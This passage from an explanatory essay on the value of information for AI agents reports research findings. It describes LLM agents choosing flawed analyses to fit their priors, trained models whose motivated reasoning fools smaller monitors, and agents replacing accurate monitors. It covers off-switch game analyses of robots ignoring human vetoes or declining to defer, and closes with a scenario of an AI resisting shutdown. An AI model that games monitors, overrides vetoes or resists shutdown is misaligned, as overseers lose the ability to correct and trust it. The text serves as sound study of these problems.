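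Their conclusions followed these beliefs. The effect was largest in the medical task, where three of the four agents consistently found harm from alcohol but not from vaccination. GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of its alcohol runs and 12% of its vaccination runs, although the numbers were the same. The agents also reported more manipulation for Venezuela and better odds for Turkey. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. Its yes-or-no answers didn't depend on the label in the medical and invasion tasks, and depended on it only slightly in the election task.

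This is strong evidence that the labels moved the agents' conclusions towards their prior beliefs, but it doesn't show that the agents did anything wrong. Two people who update correctly on the same data can reach different conclusions if they started with different credences, and anyone should need more evidence to believe that a vaccine causes throat cancer than to believe that alcohol does. Yang therefore treats motivated reasoning as a further claim about how an agent searches for, selects and evaluates evidence, and calls his evidence for it suggestive.

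That evidence comes from records of what the agents did in the medical task. The correct analysis adjusted for differences between patients before the exposure. A flawed one also adjusted for medical visits and medication recorded afterwards. In the original data, the exposure was harmful and the flawed analysis made the harm look smaller. Yang also built a version of the data in which the exposure had no effect and the flawed analysis made it look harmful. An agent that misunderstood the statistics would make the same mistake in both versions, whereas an agent protecting its beliefs would use the flawed analysis for vaccination in the first version and for alcohol in the second.

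The table gives the share of runs in which each agent chose a flawed analysis for its final answer.

| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccination | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

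GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash show the predicted reversal, though Gemini's percentages are small. Claude Opus 4.8 has the largest difference between labels when the exposure was harmful, but it never chose the flawed analysis when the exposure was harmless, so its choices show no reversal. The *last* analysis Claude ran does show a slight reversal. When the exposure was harmless, that analysis was flawed in 8% of alcohol runs and 4% of vaccination runs.

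Yang also counted the commands each agent ran after it first fitted the correct analysis. When the exposure was harmful, Claude averaged 4.5 further commands for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol, and the other three agents also ran more for vaccination. When the exposure was harmless, three of the four ran more for alcohol. Yang reads this as a sign that agents keep looking when they dislike a result. But Rao also checks more after a positive result than after a negative one, and she isn't biased. A surprising result is more likely to be a mistake, so an honest analyst has good reason to check it more carefully.

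The choice of analysis is harder to excuse, because the agents' data guide already described the visits and medication as recorded during follow-up. Anyone who knew why this mattered could have rejected the flawed analysis without seeing its result. An analyst who is unsure which method is right might reasonably take an implausible result as a sign that the method is wrong, and this would also produce a reversal. But an honest sceptic could have reported the correct estimate and explained why she still doubted that the vaccine was to blame.

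Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and vaccination. The gap fell from 88 points to 72 when Yang told the model that he wanted the exposure's total causal effect, and to 54 when he also said that the visits and medication came after the exposure. The gap between its estimated odds ratios, which compare the odds of cancer in exposed and unexposed people, shrank faster, from about 0.41 to 0.15. By the end, GLM-5.2 was reading the data in much the same way under both labels but still drawing different conclusions about half the time. That looks more like the effect of a strong prior than of a biased search.

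Training could also explain the whole pattern. A developer may well have trained its models to be careful about vaccine harm and fraud in American elections, and an agent might then avoid a "yes" whatever it believed about the evidence. Asking it beforehand which claim is more likely wouldn't separate the two explanations, since the same training could affect that answer too.

Even a purely Bayesian agent can mislead the person it works for. Suppose a technician starts, like Rao, at 10% confidence that a patient is sick, sees a positive result, and correctly moves to 50%. He reports only that "it could go either way." If Rao thinks he is describing the test result alone, she will conclude that the test was uninformative and stay at 10% instead of moving to 50%, because she has counted the low starting figure twice. Yang recommends that researchers document models' prior beliefs, and that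 people check how an agent reached its conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. He also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the results so far agreed with its beliefs. Human researchers do something similar when they commit to an analysis before seeing the data.

His datasets were synthetic. Each agent also worked alone in a single session, and a user who questioned the analysis along the way might have caught some of these errors.

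### When training rewards the answer

Yang's experiment gave the agents no reason to want either conclusion. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) created one through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs and so makes it more likely to produce them. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five separate settings. One rewarded complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded recommending risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively. They then gave each trained model principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason before answering.

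As training went on, the models followed the principles less and produced more strained arguments that they were following them. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people into combating racism. The effect appeared both in models trained to prefer safe options and in models trained to prefer risky ones, so it doesn't seem to depend on what the conclusion is.

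Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand and matched Gemini's score exactly on 27 and within one point on 46. In four of the five settings in the main experiment, Howe and Carroll prompted the model to give its own view of the right answer before going through the principles. This could exaggerate the effect by leading the model to defend an answer it had already given. They reply that the model writes everything in one go and has the instruction to address the principles from the start. When they told it only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

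They then used an untrained copy of the small model as a monitor to judge whether each answer respected the principles. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly spotted a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The monitor did worse with more information because it didn't account for the reasoning being one-sided. Howe and Carroll point out that this can happen even if the written reasoning faithfully records how the model reached its answer, because that process may itself be biased. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) instead looks for motivated reasoning in a model's internal activations, both before and after the model writes out its reasoning.

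A more capable monitor was much harder to fool. When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. But they note that AI companies commonly use monitors much smaller than the models they check, because large ones are slow and expensive to run.

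## Information about one's own plans and values

Dr Rao's test was valuable partly because her decision doesn't affect whether her patient is sick. However, whether she will treat him depends on that decision. An agent that asks about its own plans is asking partly about something it hasn't decided yet, and some philosophers think nobody can decide such a question and predict the answer at the same time.

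### Deciding and predicting

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the view that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of this view. On the weak thesis, someone choosing among several options doesn't give any of them a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she doesn't give them credences at all.

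Levi argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose Rao has no test, so sending the patient home is worth 90 to her and treating him is worth 89. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if she sends him home. She can buy the ticket and send him home, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 1. If her credence is the highest price she would pay for such a ticket, she must be certain that she will send him home. But by the weak thesis, treating him is then no longer one of her options. Only the best option is left, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that while she is deciding, she should have no credence about what she will choose.

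Wolfgang Spohn gave a shorter argument in 1977. An agent picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so her credences about her own acts play no part in the choice. For example, it is plainly bad reasoning to think, "I will probably treat him, so I should."

Rabinowicz questions the inference from being willing to buy the ticket to having the credence. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, Rao may be willing to buy the ticket and send the patient home, but if she might still treat him, she shouldn't pay the full price for the ticket alone. Levi answers that such doubts can't arise, because the combined act is by hypothesis under her control. Rabinowicz accepts that people can't have ordinary betting rates on their present options, but he thinks this shows only that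 a credence isn't always a betting rate.

He argues against Spohn that these credences can be useful. Someone who thinks she is very unlikely to choose an option can spend less time considering it. The credences also help explain why some people waver. In a well-known example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo and believes that Death is waiting in whichever city he will choose. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Aleppo more attractive, and so on.

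Hájek (2016) also rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, and Liu and Price (2019) quote several of his objections in *Heart of DARCness*. In one, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. It also seems odd that onlookers could predict his choice when he couldn't, since he usually has better evidence than they do.

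Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while the board's flaps are turning, and a detective who is still thinking through new evidence has no settled credence about the butler's guilt. They also think the gap has a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. For the person who has to decide, "What will I do?" becomes "What should I do?" A guest at a bed and breakfast who is asked whether she will have toast this morning answers by making up her mind. If the proprietor then asks whether she *expects* to order toast, that is the same question again. Liu and Price accept that she can know what she will do once she has decided. They also accept that the thesis is false on some broader meanings of "credence" and "agent", so part of the dispute is about words.

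The dispute makes little difference to most planning, because an agent evaluating a plan needs credences about what will happen *if* it carries the plan out, and both Levi and Rabinowicz allow these. It does matter in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think that, whichever choice you make, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, and that, whatever she foresaw, there is a 99% chance you will do it. Rabinowicz points out that conditional credences in both directions can fix the unconditional ones, and here your credence that you will take one box must be exactly 0.5. Levi therefore denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, a conclusion few decision theorists would accept.

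### Predicting one's later conduct

Levi allows an agent to predict her own later choices the same way she predicts other people's. Rabinowicz reports that most defenders of the thesis agree, although Spohn considered extending the thesis to future acts. An agent that couldn't make such predictions would have trouble using even the value-of-information theorem, which requires the agent to be certain that it will choose the best act after learning.

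An agent can learn about its future conduct from its past conduct. In Liu and Price's story, the guest says every day that she expects to order toast the next morning, but she never does. After a week, she has good evidence that her forecasts are wrong.

Suppose a software agent can delete a storage volume and rebuild it. Starting the job is worth 10 if the agent finishes rebuilding and −20 if it doesn't, while asking for help is worth 6. The agent should therefore start only if it is at least 87% confident of finishing. It thinks agents like itself finish either 95% or 65% of such jobs, and considers the two figures equally likely. The average is 80%, so it asks for help. But if it could learn which figure is right from a log of earlier jobs, it should read the log first. If the figure is 95%, starting is worth 8.5, and if it is 65%, the agent can still ask for help, which is worth 6. Reading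 the log before choosing is therefore worth 7.25 on average, a gain of 1.25. The agent calculates this just as Rao calculated the value of her test, although the log is about agents like itself.

A forecast can also be a way of avoiding a decision. If the agent could bind itself now to finish the job, it should decide whether to do so, using its record only to judge how far it could trust the commitment. Similarly, if the proprietor required guests to order toast a day ahead, the guest would have to decide today instead of predicting tomorrow's choice.

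### Two agents and two monitors

Whether an agent has reason to keep its sensors accurate depends on whether its goal is about the world or about the readings.

Suppose an agent runs a company's backups for 100 nights, and one backup in ten fails. An accurate monitor shows whether each backup worked. If a backup fails, the agent can rerun it, which always works but costs 0.2. Someone then offers to replace the monitor with one that shows "success" every night, even when the backup has failed.

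Two hypothetical agents receive this offer. The *backup agent* gains 1 for every night that ends with a working backup, and the *display agent* gains 1 for every night that ends with the monitor showing success.

| | Accurate monitor | Monitor that always shows success |
|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | 98 | 90 |
| Display agent | 98 | 100 |

With the accurate monitor, each agent reruns the ten failed backups at a total cost of 2. With the other monitor, the backup agent can't tell which backups have failed. Rerunning all 100 would cost 20, so it reruns none and ends up with 90 working backups. The display agent gets its 100 successes without rerunning anything. The backup agent therefore keeps the accurate monitor and the display agent replaces it, though the two behave identically until the offer comes.

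The backup agent chooses before the swap, using its current goal and knowledge of the new monitor. It foresees ten nights without a backup. It might be content afterward, particularly if it forgot that the monitor had changed, but believing that everything had worked wouldn't make up for the missed backups.

Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that AI systems would generally try to avoid fooling themselves in this way. He imagined a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible, and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could increase the count directly, but if its model of the world represents winning correctly, it will work out that this doesn't win any games.

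In a 2011 paper, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. They argued that an idealised agent that maximises a reward signal would use the box to give itself the highest reward. They also argued that an agent whose goal is to predict its observations would use it, because observations it has written itself are easy to predict, but that an agent that seeks knowledge of the world would not use the box, because it would learn nothing from such observations.

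An agent that wants its predictions to be accurate isn't necessarily an honest inquirer. Dr Brandt could perfectly predict the reports of a machine that reported every patient healthy, but the machine would be no use to her because she wants to know what her patients have.

Omohundro's argument depends on the agent representing its goal correctly. Suppose a developer trains an agent by rewarding it whenever an accurate monitor shows that its backups work. An agent that wants working backups would earn the same reward as one that wants the monitor to show success, so the training doesn't guarantee an agent that wants working backups.

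The backup agent's interest in the monitor is limited too. Keeping the monitor is worth at most 8 over the 100 nights, and after the last night the agent no longer needs it or its records. The display agent still needs accurate information about anything that threatens the display, such as a power cut or an engineer who plans to put the old monitor back.

The backup agent would also refuse to let anyone turn it into a display agent, because it foresees that it would then accept the misleading monitor. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a starker example of the same reasoning. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will by default try to stop anyone from making it want as few as possible. An agent may have reason to leave its values alone and still be unsure what they favour in a particular case.

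### Refining what one wants

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of the value-of-information theorem for this kind of uncertainty. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each considers only dividing it or fighting over it. After thinking further, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind for his pastries, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives each of them what they want.

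London and Mohseni model this kind of reflection as splitting an act into more specific ones. Suppose a woman plans to leave her savings to charity, and values this at 10. She hasn't yet considered whether to leave them to a hospice or to medical research. She expects that on reflection she would value one at 14 and the other at 6, but she doesn't know which she would value more. If she doesn't reflect, she is equally likely to choose either, so she can expect 10. If she reflects first, she can choose the better one and get 14, so reflection is worth 4.

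In general, let *A* be the act she would choose now, *u*₁ and *u*₂ the values she would give to its two versions after reflection, and *q* the probability that, if she did *A*, it would be the first version. Then

E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂] = EU(*A*)

where E is the average over everything she thinks reflection might reveal. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than any mixture of them, which gives the inequality. The equation on the right is the *reflection* assumption, that her present value for the act equals the value she expects to give it after thinking it through. There is also an *uncertainty* assumption, that she gives some positive probability to finding that the two versions differ in value. Finally, *q* must be strictly between 0 and 1.

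Free information may have no expected value, but under these assumptions refinement always has some, because it lets the agent choose between versions of an act that she had treated as the same. The value of refinement depends on what she would have done anyway. If the woman would have ended up with the better charity nine times in ten without reflecting, she should now value the plan at 13.2, and reflection adds only 0.8.

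The number *q* is a credence about the agent's own conduct. London and Mohseni use Richard Jeffrey's framework, which assigns credences to acts as well as events. Levi rejects Jeffrey's theory for that reason. London and Mohseni's proof for a single agent may survive his objection, since it requires only her credence in how she would carry out the act *if* she did it.

The reflection assumption is more demanding than it looks. A person who expects to talk herself into the more comfortable choice violates it, because she expects her later valuation to be too high. Doubts about one's later reasoning can justify refusing to reflect, for much the same reason that they can justify refusing information.

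Refinement also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if the time spent on each round of reflection is worth the same amount, and each round brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is less than the value of the time. If the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the time for each round is worth 0.8, the agent should stop after three rounds, with an expected net gain of 4.6.

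Reflection can sometimes remove a conflict between values, so the agent doesn't have to weigh them against each other. Someone who cares about both honesty and compassion may see a choice between telling a friend a painful truth and keeping quiet. If she thinks about *how* she could tell him, she may find a way that is both more honest and kinder than saying nothing. London and Mohseni prove only that this has some chance of happening, provided she hasn't ruled it out.

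The arborist arguably learned about her options and not her values, since she may have wanted the seeds all along. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise specification of commitments the agent already has, not a change in her preferences. So an agent that protects its goals needn't avoid refinement. The backup agent could think harder about which files matter most and still care about working backups. But the theorem doesn't cover someone whose basic values are open to revision.

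Refinement also doesn't necessarily bring an agent's values closer to anyone else's. The theorem measures the gain by the agent's own utility, and neither of its main assumptions involves another person. The arborist and the baker both simply wanted the orange before they reflected, but afterwards they wanted different parts of it, so both could gain.

London and Mohseni extend this result to bargaining. If two people split something evenly and then discover that each cares about only one of its two parts, and a different one, both can get all of what they want instead of half. If they discover that they weigh the parts equally, neither gains anything. Expected gains are largest when one person's weights are the exact reverse of the other's.

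They also show that refining an option in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss can be expected to open up outcomes that are good for both. The result concerns the sum of the two payoffs in the best equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who refines the option will gain. It also doesn't apply if the players know that the game will remain one of pure conflict, as in chess.

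When an agent handles other people's property, a difference between its values and theirs may be harmful. An agent told to tidy a customer's account might at first have no view about whether to archive old records or delete them. On reflection, it might prefer deletion because it saves storage, while the customer would have wanted an archive. The agent would be right to expect reflection to be worthwhile by its own standards, but that reflection would leave the customer worse off.

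### Useful for almost any goal

Almost every agent discussed so far has had some use for information, whatever its goals. Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for such a wide range of goals. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney gives a mathematical version of the claim and uses information as one of his examples.

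He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goal nobody else knows. To represent this ignorance, he draws the agent's utilities at random in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules out no goal except indifference between all outcomes. He then compares two situations the agent could put itself in, where the second lets it bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the first does, and more. The agent is more likely than not to choose the second, because it can never do worse there and for some goals it does better.

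Getting free information puts an agent in a situation like this. Rao can always ignore her test result and act as she would have without it, as in the proof of Good's theorem, to which Tarsney compares his argument. The test also lets her treat nine in ten sick patients and only one in ten healthy ones, which she couldn't do otherwise.

The argument holds even if the goal is bad. A doctor who wanted her patients to suffer would find an accurate test as useful as Rao does. She could treat only after a *negative* result, so that most of the sick would go without treatment and most of the healthy would get the side effects.

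Tarsney points out that this treatment of information is idealised, because getting real information almost always means giving something up. Most real choices involve trade-offs, where each option makes something possible that the other doesn't. Of the two monitors, for example, only the accurate one lets an agent rerun just the backups that failed, and only the other guarantees a success reading every night without reruns. Neither offers everything the other does, so we can't use his result to predict which one an agent with an unknown goal would prefer.

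He also proves that no ranking of situations by power could cover every case and still predict what such an agent would be likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first situation, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one success prefers the second, where its chance of that success is a half instead of a third. Similarly, a warning about the worst outcome and a tip about the best one may both be useful, but someone who doesn't know what an agent wants can't say which it would prefer.

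Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents are even roughly random, and he leaves open whether they will be close to human values. He assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes and is certain that its goal won't change. An agent that objected to reading private letters, for instance, might leave them unopened however useful it expected them to be.

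## Deferring to designers as a way of learning

Tarsney's argument concerned an agent whose goal nobody else knows. Designers could instead try to build an agent that wants whatever they want but is unsure what that is. Their approval or veto of a plan would then be evidence of how good the plan is, so the agent would seem to have the same reason to ask them as Dr Rao has to run a test.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hopes this reason to defer will help people keep control of machines. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay switched on because, as he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, showed how uncertainty about the goal could give the agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

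### Act, stop or ask

In the game, a robot has one plan, which is worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only credences about it. The robot wants what is best for her. It moves first and has three options.

| The robot's move | Payoff if she would approve | Payoff if she would veto |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and do as she says | *U* | 0 |

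The top row covers anything that takes the decision away from her, including disabling the off switch. The bottom row is deference.

A rational human approves the plan if *U* is zero or more and vetoes it if *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever *U* is, that is at least as much as the robot would get by acting and at least as much as it would get by switching itself off. So it is also true on average:

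E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E is the average weighted by the robot's credences. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some credence both to the plan being harmful and to it being beneficial.

This inequality has the same form as the value-of-information theorem. The human's answer corresponds to Rao's test result. A yes or no is worth as much to the robot as learning the exact value of *U*, because the robot only has to decide whether to carry out one plan.

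*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the figures for Russell's example, in which Rob, a software assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks *U*, the booking's value to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

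Let *G* be what Rob expects Alice to gain from cases where she would like the hotel, and *L* what it expects her to lose from cases where she wouldn't, each weighted by its probability. Here *G* is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and *L* is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking without asking is worth *G* − *L*, and deferring is worth *G*, because Alice's veto removes the losses. Asking her first therefore adds *L* to the plan's expected value.

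All of this depends on Alice's answer tracking *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would give Rob a mixture of *U* and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two.

### When the answer may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a very confident robot has a reason to ask. But the reason may be slight. In Neth's version of the example, Rob thinks *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. The probability that Alice would approve is 0.9, and the hotels she would approve are worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 40.5.

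Suppose that Alice's answer is wrong with probability *ε*, however much or little the hotel is worth to her. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she would enjoy. Deferring is then worth (1 − *ε*)*G* − *εL*, since some good hotels get a veto and some bad ones get approval. Booking without asking is better than this if

*ε* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

In Neth's version the threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. In Russell's it is 8/26, so Rob should defer to Alice even if she is wrong 30% of the time. If the range ran from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in 10,000 would be enough to stop Rob from asking. Neth observes that making Rob more confident can produce such a case for any error rate above zero.

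The 1.2% figure assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means more mistakes. If *β* is 5, she wrongly vetoes a hotel worth 5 to her 27% of the time, but one worth 30 only 0.25% of the time. Over Neth's range of −10 to 90, she answers wrongly in about 6% of cases, but deferring is still worth about 40.2, so Rob should ask.

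So the robot's choice depends on how serious the human's mistakes are as well as how frequent they are. A noisy line or a lie may well lead to serious mistakes. So may a failure to understand, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be sure that the toddler should arrive safely, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is driving well, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

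Asking may also have a downside. If an interruption makes Alice worse off by 1, Rob should still ask in Russell's version, where her answer is worth 8, but not in Neth's, where it is worth only 0.5.

### Listening and deferring

If the error rate in Neth's version is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, less than the 40 Rob gets by booking. Yet Rob satisfies every premise of the value-of-information theorem, so hearing Alice's answer for free can't make Rob worse off in expectation.

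Neth's explanation is that deferring changes Rob's options. After a veto, Rob's credence that Alice would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. If Rob could still choose after hearing her, it would book despite the veto, and its expected value would be 40, the same as if it had never asked. Deferring removes the option of booking after a veto. The theorem requires the options to stay the same, so it gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice but no reason to defer to her.

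The difference doesn't matter if the human is always right, because Rob would never want to override her. It starts to matter when her error rate reaches 1.2%. At that point booking becomes better than deferring, and booking after a veto becomes better than accepting it, so a robot that declines to defer in this game would also have ignored the veto.

Neth accepts that Rob should ignore the veto if his prior credences are reasonable, because Alice has probably made a mistake and will be glad of the hotel. But the off-switch game was attractive because people don't know how to write down their preferences correctly, and a robot that always asked would protect them from their errors. If the robot asks only when its prior is suitable, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier. He borrows an example from Russell in which a plan to stop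 climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident people wouldn't mind, and slightly doubtful that it would understand their answer, might go ahead without asking.

Neth also argues that real agents may not value even listening. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so an advanced agent could refuse information because it doubts its own reasoning, as Ann did about coin tosses.

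Designers could make the robot less confident, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of a customer's preferences and may trust that reading too much or too little. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait for approval but reduced its usefulness, more steeply when it had more plans to choose from.

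### Learning from what people say first

In the original game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns from the human before it chooses. In the paper's example, a cook compares several pairs of risottos made with different amounts of butter and tells the robot which one in each pair she prefers. The robot estimates her taste for butter from these comparisons. It can then make a new risotto at once, keep to her usual recipe, or propose the new one and let her decide.

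The results match those of the original game. If the cook is perfectly rational, deferring is always among the best choices. If she sometimes confuses two risottos she likes about equally, a robot that is certain of her taste never defers, and an uncertain robot defers only if its uncertainty is large enough relative to her errors. If communicating lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain of her taste won't defer even to a rational cook.

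Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Robots that also tracked how uncertain their estimate was sometimes deferred, and the three methods of calculating that uncertainty gave similar results. The paper concludes that AI systems that ignore uncertainty risk disabling their off switches. This is strongly worded, since the model counts any decision not to defer as disabling the switch, even though a robot that cooks without asking may have left its switch alone.

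### A wrong model of the human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better for her than one that follows her literal orders. But to override her orders for her benefit, the robot needs an accurate model of what she wants.

But suppose Alice cares about price, location and noise, and Rob's model of her leaves out noise. If she vetoes a cheap, central hotel because it is above a nightclub, Rob can only interpret the veto as a mistake. After a few more such vetoes, he will conclude that Alice often makes mistakes, and will start to override her when she is right.

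Milli and colleagues found that this pattern holds generally. Robots whose models left out something the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, while robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient. They therefore advise designers to err towards more complex models. They also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is too simple. A robot that looks for the preferences that best explain a human's orders should nearly always obey her *first* order, because some preference can almost always explain a single order. If the robot is inclined to disobey even that order, its model is probably missing something and it should be more obedient.

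Carey (2017) is more pessimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carey describes scenarios in which a programmer's error removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. In the hotel example, if a bug makes Rob certain that Alice can't dislike any hotel, *L* is zero and Rob can learn nothing useful from her veto. Any chance that she will veto by mistake is then a reason to book without asking.

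*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents Milli and Carey as disagreeing about whether a robot's readiness to disregard people is a feature or a bug. It can be either, depending on whether the robot's model is right, which the robot can't check using that same model. Carey prefers systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly, to systems that obey only if the programmers got a whole set of prior credences right.

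### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and an assistant that shares her goal.

In one of their examples, an assistant has code meant to delete files from a woman's computer. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of an old or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table gives the value of running it.

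| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and on version 2.0 she should agree. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows the code is modern whenever it asks, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Their average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. The assistant acts without asking in half the cases, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she makes no mistakes.

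The problem arises because the assistant can't tell her which type of code it has. If it could tell her, it could defer every time and she would refuse only the two harmful combinations, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

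Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. A second example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the woman can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask and for her to agree only on version 2.0. That policy is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to ask about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. That policy is worth 4/3. The assistant defers less when she sees more, because she can make better use of the hint she gets from being asked. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which an assistant that always defers would almost never defer if it could send one more kind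 of message.

More information never lowers the value of the *best* pair of policies, but people may not find that pair. If the woman draws no conclusions from being asked, telling her more can lower the expected payoff. An assistant acting in her interest could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

In these examples, the human is better off on average when the assistant sometimes acts alone. That is good for her only if the assistant really shares her goal, and an off switch is supposed to protect her if it doesn't. Designers who aren't sure it does might prefer an assistant that always asks, even though the human would lose 3/4 on average in the first example if it does.

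### Fully updated deference

In the original game, a robot can learn what a human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other ways to learn this, it might disable its off switch, use them, and then decide for itself.

Researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider this a fundamental obstacle. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work, sets out the argument. The following example illustrates it with invented figures and a toy case from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI has been making blue paperclips, and sees people rushing to switch it off. It concludes that they don't want blue paperclips, and are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples. On the AI's scale, making only the right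 product scores 100, making only the wrong one scores 0, and making half of each scores 50. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue their goal themselves, less efficiently, and score 70.

| Option | Expected value by the AI's standard |
|---|---|
| Guess, or make half of each | 50 |
| Allow the shutdown | 70 |
| Resist the shutdown, find out which is right, then make it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

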